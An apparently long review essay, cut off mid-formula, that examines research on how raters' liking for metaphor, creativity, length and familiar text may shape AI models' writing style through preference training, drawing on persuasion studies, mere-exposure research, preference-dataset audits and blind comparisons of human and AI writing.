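Experiments on persuasion test metaphor more directly, typically by giving some people a message with a metaphor and others a literal version, then measuring their attitudes. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, combined such experiments and found a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.12. Brugman, Burgers and Vis, in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled political experiments with 34,783 participants and also found small effects, which varied from study to study.

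If attitudes follow a bell curve and equal numbers of people read each version, a correlation of 0.09 means that a random reader of the metaphorical message will be more persuaded than a random reader of the literal one about 55% of the time. The earlier worked example had the same preference rate, and training there raised a figure of speech from 10% of answers to 45%. The comparison is very loose, because being persuaded by a message isn't the same as preferring it to another. Still, an effect that persuasion researchers call small could be large enough to matter in training.

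Sopory and Dillard also found that metaphor made the source of a message seem slightly more dynamic (a correlation of 0.06) but had no detectable effect on how competent or trustworthy it seemed. Of the six explanations they compared for metaphor's persuasive effect, the best supported was that metaphor helps people organise the arguments in a message. If that is right, some of the effect comes from a real benefit to the reader, and a rater who rewards metaphor isn't necessarily making a mistake.

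### The penalty for needlessly long words

Wording meant to impress can also make readers think less of a text. In a poll of 110 Stanford students, 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) tested whether this works. He made some texts harder by replacing words with their longest synonyms, made another easier with shorter synonyms, and compared two existing translations of Descartes. He also printed one essay in a hard-to-read font.

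| Text | Students | Rating | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate admission essays | 71 | Acceptance (−7 to 7) | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, with his name | 39, shared with next row | Author's intelligence (1–7) | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, anonymous | | Author's intelligence | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract | 85 | Author's intelligence | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Essay in two fonts | 51 | Author's intelligence | 4.50 | 4.04 |

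The harder version did worse every time, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Oppenheimer reports the first two experiments as significant at the 0.05 level, but the F statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 for the essays and 0.06 for Descartes. The font result is significant only on a one-sided test. The consistent direction of the effect across different texts is better evidence than any single experiment.

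Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency: readers struggle with the text and attribute the difficulty to the author. This would also account for the results with rhyme, where easier wording earned higher ratings. It accounts less well for "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which is hard to make sense of. Readers may expect a profound sentence to be difficult, but not an admission essay. Oppenheimer suggests that his results might reverse if readers believed that difficult texts came from more intelligent authors.

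The long synonyms in these experiments added effort without adding meaning. A good metaphor may be worth the effort, as with Giora's advertisement that took longer to read and pleased people more. Oppenheimer's results therefore suggest that readers penalize needless difficulty, which could apply to a strained metaphor but not to every unfamiliar one. He also warns that experts might react differently to jargon, because they find it easier to read.

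In Oppenheimer's fifth experiment, 27 students read either a clean copy of an essay or one that was hard to read because the printer was low on toner. Those with the faded copy could see that the author wasn't to blame, and they rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for the clean copy. Oppenheimer thinks they overcorrected for the poor printing. The sample was very small, but raters who are told to ignore ornate language might similarly mark it down too far.

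### How repetition changes liking and belief

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc named the "mere exposure effect", people's tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even without a reward. One explanation is that repetition makes the thing easier to process. Another is that people are wary of anything new and relax once it has proved harmless.

The effect has limits. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking tends to follow an inverted U as exposures add up. The later decline is often called wear-out. A simple equation for such a curve is

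liking after n exposures = a + bn − cn²

where a is the starting level and b and c are positive. Liking peaks at n = b/(2c), so a small c means that people take a long time to tire. The meta-analysis found this shape for things people saw but not for things they heard. doc.surf's *mere exposure effect*, an encyclopedia entry, cites an earlier meta-analysis of 208 experiments in which the effect typically peaked within 10 to 20 presentations.

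This evidence doesn't imply that people tire of a metaphor straight away. A rater might mark down an unfamiliar figure of speech that users would come to like, so single ratings could undervalue novelty. But researchers have mostly used drawings, photographs, music, nonsense words and similar material, which doesn't depend on surprise as a joke or fresh metaphor does. The experiments described here don't show how quickly people tire of jokes, slogans or metaphors with repetition.

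Berlyne's theory, which also uses an inverted U, suggests that the effect of repetition depends on how novel a phrase is at first. A phrase that is too strange to enjoy could improve as it becomes familiar, but one already at the most enjoyable level of novelty, such as "a peace of paper", can only become less enjoyable. Giora's hypothesis also suggests that such phrases lose their appeal, because a new meaning that readers have learned to expect no longer contrasts with the familiar one. If raters favour moderately novel figures of speech, they may be selecting the ones that lose their appeal soonest.

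Repeated exposure affects belief differently from liking. People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for publication bias, repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, a much larger effect than metaphor has on persuasion.

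In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, 51 people rated the truth of statements they had seen up to nine times before. Repeated statements averaged 4.49 and new ones 3.76. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings slightly better than a straight line. On such a curve, the first repetition raises the rating about three times as much as going from seven repetitions to nine.

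These experiments used statements rather than figures of speech, but repetition might affect explanatory metaphors in the same way. Someone who has read a dozen times that a computer's memory "is a desk" may be tired of the comparison and yet more convinced that it is accurate. If so, liking a misleading metaphor less wouldn't protect the user from believing it.

### One rating and many uses

A single rating can differ from a regular user's experience. Suppose a figure of speech adds 0.5 points to an answer's rating when someone first reads it, and with each later reading adds 0.1 points less than the time before. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above establishes such values for assistants' answers.

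The figure of speech has a value of 0.6 − 0.1n at the nth exposure, and its total value over the first n exposures is 0.05n(11 − n).

| Meeting | Value of this use | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6th | 0 | 1.5 |
| 7th | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 11th | −0.5 | 0 |
| 12th | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 20th | −1.4 | −9.0 |

The user would be better off without the figure of speech from the seventh time they see it, and by the twelfth it has done more harm than good overall. A rater seeing it for the first time still gives it an extra half point.

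Training can make a figure of speech more frequent, so readers see it for the twelfth time sooner. If it appears in 10% of answers, someone who reads a dozen answers a day will see it for the twelfth time after about ten days. At 45%, the level in the earlier worked example, that takes just over two days.

The result depends heavily on how quickly people tire of a figure of speech. If boredom grows more slowly with each repetition, as illusory truth does, the value of seeing the figure for the nth time might be 0.5 − 0.2 ln(n). The second exposure is then worth 0.14 points less than the first, a slightly larger drop than before, but exposures don't have negative value until the 13th, and the total doesn't turn negative until the 31st. Long gaps between exposures could delay both further if people forget the figure in between. Variety might not help as much, since a user can tire of whimsical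 creatures in general even if a goblin replaces the dragon. OpenAI's users noticed this kind of accumulation.

Heavy users' losses can also exceed the gains of a majority who enjoy the figure. Suppose nine users in ten meet the figure three times and the tenth meets it 40 times, and that its value follows the original straight line but never drops below −0.5. Each light user enjoys every exposure and gains 1.2 points in total, but the heavy user loses 14.5, so the average is a loss of 0.37 points per user.

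However, a rater who compares hundreds of answers from the same model may see the dragon metaphor more often in a week than most users do in a year. That rater's later choices would reflect some wear-out, and could even understate how much an occasional user would enjoy the metaphor. To distinguish such raters from those who are new to the metaphor, a developer would need to know how many times each rater had already seen something similar.

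## What records of human preferences show about style

Preference datasets record which of two whole answers people chose, often to questions they had written. Researchers have searched several public datasets for the traits that raters prefer, and the clearest are length and formatting. Raters also tend to choose answers that seem creative, and in some settings funny ones, but another analysis suggests that they lean towards conventional text.

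### How an audit works

An audit starts with pairs of answers and a record of which one raters chose. For each pair, a person or a model then notes which answer has more of a trait, such as humour, or that the trait doesn't apply. If raters chose the funnier answer much more than half the time, humour is associated with winning.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, express this association as a single number:

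strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of all pairs in which one answer has more of the trait. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the rater chose that answer. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a trait can score near zero because raters don't care about it or because it rarely comes up. In one dataset, one answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs, so offensiveness had a strength of 0.005 even though raters chose the more offensive answer in 87% of those pairs.

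A strong association between a trait and winning doesn't show that raters chose answers for that trait, because two answers usually differ in many ways. A better model may write answers that are both more accurate and more creative, and then creativity will predict winning even if raters care only about accuracy. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which emphasising sustainability was associated with a 34-percentage-point lower chance of winning. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain this. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. An answer containing a metaphor could also lose because the metaphor has little to do with the request, even if raters have no dislike of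 metaphors.

Preference data also can't show whether raters like a feature that both answers share. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both answers are whimsical, one with a "mumbling pot" and the other with a "kitchen-bramble", so a rater's choice between them doesn't show whether people prefer whimsy to plain prose.

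### Creativity and humour in three datasets

Findeis and colleagues had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash label 40 traits in three datasets. The first was a sample of 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. The second, MultiPref, contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. The third, PRISM, has about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial subjects and questions of value.

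In Chatbot Arena, the traits most associated with winning were structured formatting (a score of 0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), and examples and confidence (0.10 each). Conciseness had the most negative score (−0.09), followed by an evasive tone (−0.07), then admissions of uncertainty and refusals (−0.05 each).

The 40 traits don't include metaphor or ornate wording. The closest are creativity and humour, which had strengths of only 0.07 and 0.02 in Chatbot Arena. Those figures are low largely because they are weighted by how often each trait applied, and these two seldom did. The table removes that weighting and shows how often raters chose the answer with more of each trait and, in brackets, the share of pairs to which the trait applied.

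| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 58% (96%) | 68% (96%) | 64% (94%) |
| More structured formatting | 62% (71%) | 75% (47%) | 73% (20%) |
| More creative and original | 65% (22%) | 77% (14%) | 69% (10%) |
| More humour | 69% (5%) | 73% (2%) | 42% (1%) |
| More casual language | 60% (12%) | 60% (7%) | 35% (17%) |
| More formal language | 53% (46%) | 62% (37%) | 65% (59%) |

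Where Gemini saw a difference in creativity, raters in all three datasets favoured the more creative answer, and by a wider margin than they favoured the longer one. In the earlier worked example, a preference of only 55% was enough to make a figure of speech more than four times as common. A preference of 65% would have a much larger effect if creativity itself were the cause. (The PRISM figure for humour rests on roughly 80 pairs and could easily be due to chance.)

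These numbers are some of the best evidence that raters reward playful or original writing, but it isn't clear what Gemini's label "creative and original" covered. Gemini probably applied it most often when users had asked for stories, poems or ideas, where originality is part of a good answer. It could also have applied the label to answers that were simply better. Two of the researchers checked Gemini's labels against their own on 101 pairs. When they and Gemini both marked a trait as applying, they picked the same answer 88% of the time on average, but the ten traits they checked did not include creativity or humour.

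### Changes in the models

The team also compared ten models from three companies with the older GPT-4o, using 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Here a positive strength means a model showed more of a trait than GPT-4o did. The team repeated the labelling with Claude Haiku 4.5, in case Gemini favoured models from its own family.

| Creativity compared with GPT-4o | Gemini's labels | Claude's labels |
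|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Both labellers' scores for creativity rose with each Claude model, fell and recovered in ChatGPT, and stayed fairly high in Gemini. The size of the differences varied widely between labellers, which is another reason to treat the 65% figure with caution. Humour also rose across the Claude models, from 0.01 to 0.06 by Gemini's labels and from 0.00 to 0.32 by Claude's.

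Across all 40 traits, ChatGPT's scores varied about twice as much between versions as those of Claude or Gemini. This suggests that decisions inside a company also affect its models' traits, since models trained on similar votes should have moved in the same direction if nothing else had changed.

### Experts, non-experts and an AI judge

In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, assessed every pair. All of them favoured similar traits, but to different degrees. The strength of the preference for length was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 to 0.23 among experts, 0.25 to 0.26 among non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo.

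Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and AI judges even more so, may rely on simpler rules. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if experts are less consistent. If they weigh more considerations or disagree more with one another, any single trait will predict their choices less well. The largest gaps were in length, formatting and formality, so the comparison doesn't establish that experts are less drawn to jokes or original imagery.

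### Where jokes win and where they lose

Movva and colleagues identified traits from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its content and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learned to describe these differences with 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to a given pair. The researchers used GPT-5 to write a short description of each feature from examples. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so that taste would have more influence.

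They had another model label twelve features in each dataset to compare the datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena and on Reddit, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless answers. Raters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, while in PRISM this tone had the largest negative effect of any feature. Findeis and colleagues found the same contrast with a different method, and the table gives their figures for casual language.

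The setting explains much of this. PRISM's raters were often discussing subjects such as abortion and religion, where a breezy answer can seem disrespectful. Reddit users were voting on other people's public comments, where a joke may entertain many readers who don't need the advice. Informal language raised a Reddit comment's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and a witty one-liner in place of advice raised it by 3. A developer who mixes these datasets without recording the setting may train a reward model with an average preference for jokes that suits neither group.

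One result gives some support to the rival view that raters dislike novelty. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and preferences, recommending "off-the-beaten-path options" lowered an answer's chance of winning by 7 points. But this result concerns unfamiliar suggestions, and raters who dislike those may not object to unfamiliar wording, such as a new metaphor.

### The Llama 4 version in Chatbot Arena

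Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version was on Chatbot Arena, and users noticed that it was much chattier. The Arena team published the experimental version's answers, so Findeis and colleagues could give the public version the same prompts and compare the two.

The Arena version differed greatly in style. On a scale with a maximum of 1, it scored 0.97 for length, 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for complimenting the user's question and 0.83 for casual language. It followed requested formats slightly less well (−0.14).

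The comparison of Meta's two versions shows that versions of a model can differ greatly in manner, but it doesn't show which part of the experimental version's manner won votes. Voters compared that version with other models, not with the public version, and its length, emojis, flattery and jokes all appeared together. In the 2024 sample of votes, length had a strength of 0.16, enthusiasm 0.03, compliments 0.02 and emojis 0.00. If voters' tastes had stayed the same, length probably helped the experimental version more than its exuberance did.

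Chatbot Arena's voters often chose answers that complied with harmful requests over answers that refused, and this preference may also have affected the rankings independently of style. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the clearest of these cases and recalculated the rankings, a model listed as Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

### Raters with instructions

Voters in Chatbot Arena can choose for any reason they like. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a more controlled process, in which three to five people with written guidelines judged each pair of answers. They scored both for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which was better, by how much and why.

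The final preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, which suggests that style had little separate influence. However, the same people gave both judgments, and they could have given a charming answer a higher helpfulness score. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time, so something else must have influenced their choice.

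Raters' written reasons may help to identify what swayed them. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 explanations against the features their method had found in each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those absent from the pair. But people don't always know what swayed them, as with the students who denied that rhyme had influenced them.

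Raters who are given instructions also differ in taste. *Diverging Preferences* categorizes the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang and colleagues extended. Differences in aesthetic taste contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, and differences in the preferred amount of detail to 38% and 44%. The average preference for a figure of speech could therefore be close to zero even if some raters love it and others can't stand it.

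### The preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, make the strongest case for the rival view. They trace typicality bias to people's liking for familiar, easily processed text. To test the idea, they write the reward that raters give an answer as

reward = true value + α × ln(old probability) + noise

The old probability is the probability a base model assigns to the answer. If α is positive, raters score typical text higher than its value alone would justify.

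The test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and examined whether the more probable answer received the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a margin of error of 0.07, so they are extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

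The researchers measured probability per token (a word or part of a word). On the Bradley-Terry scale, an α of 0.57 means that an answer whose tokens are on average 10% more probable would win about 51.4% of the time. This preference is small, though training could enlarge it.

The more probable of two equally correct answers may also be more coherent or relevant, and raters would then be right to prefer it. Length could matter too, since later words in a long answer are often easier to predict from the earlier ones. Matching the answers for coherence and length as well would make a stricter test.

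### How training sharpens the preference

The formula for the trained model multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β). Zhang and colleagues put their expression for the reward into it. Because exp((α/β) × ln(old probability)) is the old probability raised to the power α/β, the result is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true value / β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves the old probability raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from the less likely answers to the more likely ones.

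Suppose a user asks for a one-line metaphor for a busy processor, and the base model has two candidates:

- "Your processor is working overtime to keep up with you."
- "Your processor is a small dragon with too many errands."

Suppose also that the lines are equally good and that the base model writes the overtime line three times as often as the dragon line, or 75% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The odds in favor of the overtime line rise from 3 to 1 to about 1,570 to 1, so the tuned model almost never writes the dragon line.

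This almost certainly overstates the effect, because the estimate of α came from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, α has to be divided by the number of tokens. For lines of about 11 tokens, the exponent is then roughly 1.5, and the overtime line's share rises from 75% to 84%. For two 100-token answers that also start at 75% and 25%, the larger share rises only to 76%. The effect favors the more likely answer in both cases, but the published estimates don't establish that it is strong enough to make a model repeat itself.

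Assistants repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun, about a coffee that "got mugged". Raters' preferences are one possible cause, and training on example answers is another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research in which some models' answers lost the most variety while the models were learning to imitate example answers, and other models' answers lost the most during preference training.

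In Zhang and colleagues' tests, asking a model for five jokes with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This shows that the model can still produce less typical answers, but it doesn't test whether raters caused its answers to narrow. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well.

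### Can raters like figures of speech and still favour familiar ones?

The coffee joke is both playful and the most predictable joke available, which suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Raters might reward an answer for containing a figure of speech and, separately, for being typical. Training would then produce more figures of speech but a narrower range of them.

The formulas can show whether this works. Suppose the base model has three equally useful lines. It writes the plain one 80% of the time, the overtime metaphor 15% and the dragon 5%. Suppose also that raters favour figures of speech 55% of the time, all else equal, that β = 0.1 as before, and that typicality bias raises the original probabilities to the power 1.5.

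| What raters reward | Plain | Overtime | Dragon | Dragon's share of the metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Figures of speech only | 35% | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| Typicality only | 91% | 7% | 1% | 16% |
| Both | 58% | 35% | 7% | 16% |

With both preferences, metaphors rise from 20% to 42% of answers, and the stock phrase accounts for most of the increase. The dragon metaphor becomes slightly more common overall but makes up a smaller share of the metaphors. A user could reasonably complain that such an assistant is too flowery and too predictable.

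The outcome depends on the relative strength of the two preferences. Typicality bias disfavors every metaphor here, because the plain line is the most probable. If the preference for figures of speech were weaker, metaphors would become rarer, and so would the overtime line.

In a long answer, typicality bias would barely penalize a single metaphor. Suppose a new metaphor takes up 10 tokens of a 300-token answer, and each of those tokens is about a third as probable as in a plain version. The average log-probability falls by about 0.04, which lowers the reward by about 0.02. If raters prefer answers with figures of speech 55% of the time, that preference adds 0.20 to the reward, ten times as much. This calculation assumes that raters respond to the average log-probability, and one surprising phrase may well affect them more than the average suggests.

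The evidence is mixed for the idea that raters like figures of speech but prefer familiar ones. Errington's readers liked a stock metaphor best when it had a modest new extension, which suggests that the ideal figure is easy to follow but not completely familiar. Raters also favoured answers that Gemini labelled "creative and original", which counts somewhat against their wanting only the most familiar figures, though the label covers far more than imagery. A direct test would have raters compare, in pairs, three versions of an answer that differ only in having no metaphor, a stock one or a fresh one. If the idea is right, raters would choose the stock version over both of the others.

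## Blind comparisons of writing by lay readers and experts

Preference records show which answers raters chose, but not whether experienced writers would have chosen the same ones. Researchers have compared the two groups by asking people to judge texts without knowing who wrote them. Most of these experiments compare human writing with AI writing, so they don't isolate metaphor or novelty. They are still useful because readers and editors often comment on ornate and hackneyed language.

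### Five-sentence stories

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) collected very short stories from 60 members of the British public and 60 language models. Each story had to use three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", in an unconventional way. The experts, two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, rated all 431 usable stories on a five-point scale. Another 96 members of the public rated 273 of the stories, and the researchers also used Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 as judges.

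| Judges | Creativity: human stories | Creativity: AI stories | Effectiveness: human stories | Effectiveness: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 3.87 | 2.17 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 2.86 | 4.14 |

The experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the AI stories for creativity. The non-experts rated the AI stories 1.19 points higher, and the AI judges rated them 1.85 points higher. The groups split the same way on effectiveness, so their disagreement wasn't only about what "creative" means.

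In the experts' favourite human story about petrol, the narrator meets the actor Vin Diesel at a gym and learns a better way to "get my pump on". The pun resembles Giora's optimal innovations because familiar words take on a second meaning while the first remains recognisable. The AI stories tended to involve magic and repeat one another's ideas. For the words "stamp", "letter" and "send", the AI stories that the experts rated highest and lowest had almost the same premise, postage stamps that contain emotions.

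The researchers then looked for measurable features that predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher scores to stories that differed in meaning from the others written with the same three words. Non-experts and AI judges gave higher scores to stories with more distinct words, and lower scores to stories that differed from the rest. But the AI stories were both wordier and more alike, and the analysis did not account for who wrote each story, so any feature typical of AI stories would have predicted high lay ratings whether or not readers cared about it. The results therefore fit both the suspicion that lay raters reward elaborate writing and the rival view that they mark down novelty, without establishing either.

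The non-experts also guessed who had written each story and explained their guesses. They described AI stories as "verbose", "elaborate" and "formulaic", with "lots of pointless adjectives", and human stories as simpler, more relatable and easier to follow. These comments are surprising because the group gave the AI stories higher scores. Perhaps some people thought elaborate writing was creative but didn't enjoy it, or perhaps those who complained weren't the ones who gave the high scores.

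The experts also read far more of the stories, since each rated all 431, while each non-expert rated about 14 if the work was evenly shared. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, so an expert would have read it 33 times and a typical non-expert perhaps once. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from repetition rather than the experts' training. Repetition also affects long-standing users of an assistant.

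### Longer fiction

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five earlier datasets covering a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story and estimated how much each feature mattered to each reader. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence complexity, varied vocabulary and readability. The second, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes of emotion. Both groups gave similar weight to typicality.

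Business students preferred the AI text 58% of the time. In the two datasets rated by critics and writers, the figures were 13% and 2%. This gap reflects the texts as well as the readers, because the groups read different things. The students compared a small model's film synopses with those of ordinary writers, while the 2% comes from comparing early chatbots' writing with stories from *The New Yorker*.

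Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by giving both groups the same kind of comparison. Three AI models and people who had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers saw pairs of one human and one AI excerpt and chose the better written. The reported odds ratios imply that the experts chose the AI excerpt roughly 27% of the time and the general readers roughly 57%. The experts had also written the human excerpts. They never judged their own work, but they may have favoured a style they shared through their training.

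### Poems that make sense

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed non-experts poems by famous poets and ChatGPT's imitations of those poets. Readers correctly told human from AI poems 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. Davis (2024) disagreed about the quality of ChatGPT's poetry in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

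The explanation is plausible because it fits processing fluency theory, but a difference in average ratings doesn't test it. A Czech experiment gives some further evidence because it included nonsense poems, which readers don't expect to understand fully. For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut existing poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. Each of 126 readers, mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers, rated 16 stanzas and never saw both the human and AI continuations of the same poem. The table shows average ratings on a five-point scale that appears to run from 0 to 4.

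| Quality | Modern: human | Modern: AI | Nonsense: human | Nonsense: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 1.61 | 2.49 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Imaginative | 1.78 | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.10 |
| Playful | 1.64 | 1.86 | 2.56 | 2.40 |

Across both genres, readers liked the AI stanzas more than the human ones (2.0 against 1.4). In the modern poems, they thought the AI stanzas made much more sense and were also more imaginative. In the nonsense poems, they thought the AI stanzas made about as much sense as the human ones and were no more imaginative. This fits the idea that readers give credit for imagination only when they can follow a poem, but two genres are too few to establish that.

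In the modern stanzas, GPT-4.5 also often added rhyme to free verse, which may have raised its ratings. Readers judged each stanza without the lines before it, which could have hurt the human stanzas more if they depended on the rest of the poem and GPT-4.5's were more self-contained.

### The faults that editors mark

Unlike ratings, edits show which words put an expert off. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked 18 writers with MFA training to improve 1,057 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. About four fifths of the paragraphs were literary fiction, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice. The writers made 8,035 edits and categorized each by the fault it addressed.

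| Fault | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense | about 17% together |

Purple prose is writing so elaborate that it distracts the reader, often through too many adjectives and metaphors. It shares the last row with two other faults, so the editors can't have corrected it more often than cliché, and they probably corrected it less often. However, the models had instructions to avoid both clichés and "ornamental language", so both faults might be more common in ordinary use.

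In one paragraph, a character's realization that she was alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket". The editor marked the simile as a cliché and replaced it with a plain statement that her mother would never come back, which gave the reader more information.

Editors didn't always prefer plain language, though. Three edited a passage in which numbers were "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One cut it to "The numbers stared back", which is still a metaphor. Another deleted the phrase as redundant. The third called it a cliché but replaced it with a more unusual image of numbers "barreling over one another". These edits would give a reward model consistent evidence against the riddle simile, but conflicting evidence about whether to use metaphor at all.

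The editors knew that AI had written the paragraphs, but not which model, and their job was to find faults. The shares show which features of AI writing trained writers want to change, but not that cliché is more common in AI writing than in human writing, because there was no set of human paragraphs edited in the same way.

### Scientific writing

Assistants mostly write practical prose rather than fiction or poetry. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from research papers, using prompts that scientists had said they use on their own drafts. Twenty researchers in natural language processing then compared 200 original passages with the AI versions, and two of them judged each pair.

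On a scale where 2 means a strong preference for the AI version and 0 means no preference, the averages were:

- 0.44 for clarity
- 0.25 for excitement
- 0.12 for authenticity
- 0.08 for trustworthiness, which was not statistically significant

These readers were experts in the subject, but they didn't prefer the human text. Literary training and knowledge of a field may therefore lead to different judgments of AI writing. The result also complicates Oppenheimer's finding that needlessly long words make a text less appealing, because the AI versions tended to have longer words across the full set of 3,000 rewrites. Some of the prompts asked for better coherence or readability, and those improvements may have outweighed the effect of the longer words.

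The study didn't measure metaphor, so it can't show whether figurative language made the passages more exciting. The researchers also chose the 200 pairs from those that GPT-3.5 had changed most, and lighter edits might have had smaller effects. In interviews with five of the raters, most comments about AI writing were negative, although the ratings overall favoured it. Raters' comments about style may again be a poor guide to their choices.

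### When readers hardly agree

Averages for lay readers and experts can also hide large differences within each group. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology undergraduates compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. Each pair contained one story from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and one from a model without that training. On average, two students chose the same story 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.070.

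The students weren't simply guessing, because six of the seven made overall choices that matched their own judgments on at least one specific quality, such as engagement or empathy, fairly well, and all seven agreed on a few pairs. Their tastes evidently differed, with one student preferring the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%, and most of the stories were close enough in quality for those tastes to decide the outcome. An AI judge that the researchers had tuned to match earlier human ratings chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, compared with 55.2% of the students' votes.

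Low agreement doesn't mean that a preference is too weak to affect training. If a share p of raters prefers one version, the chance that two random raters agree is

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

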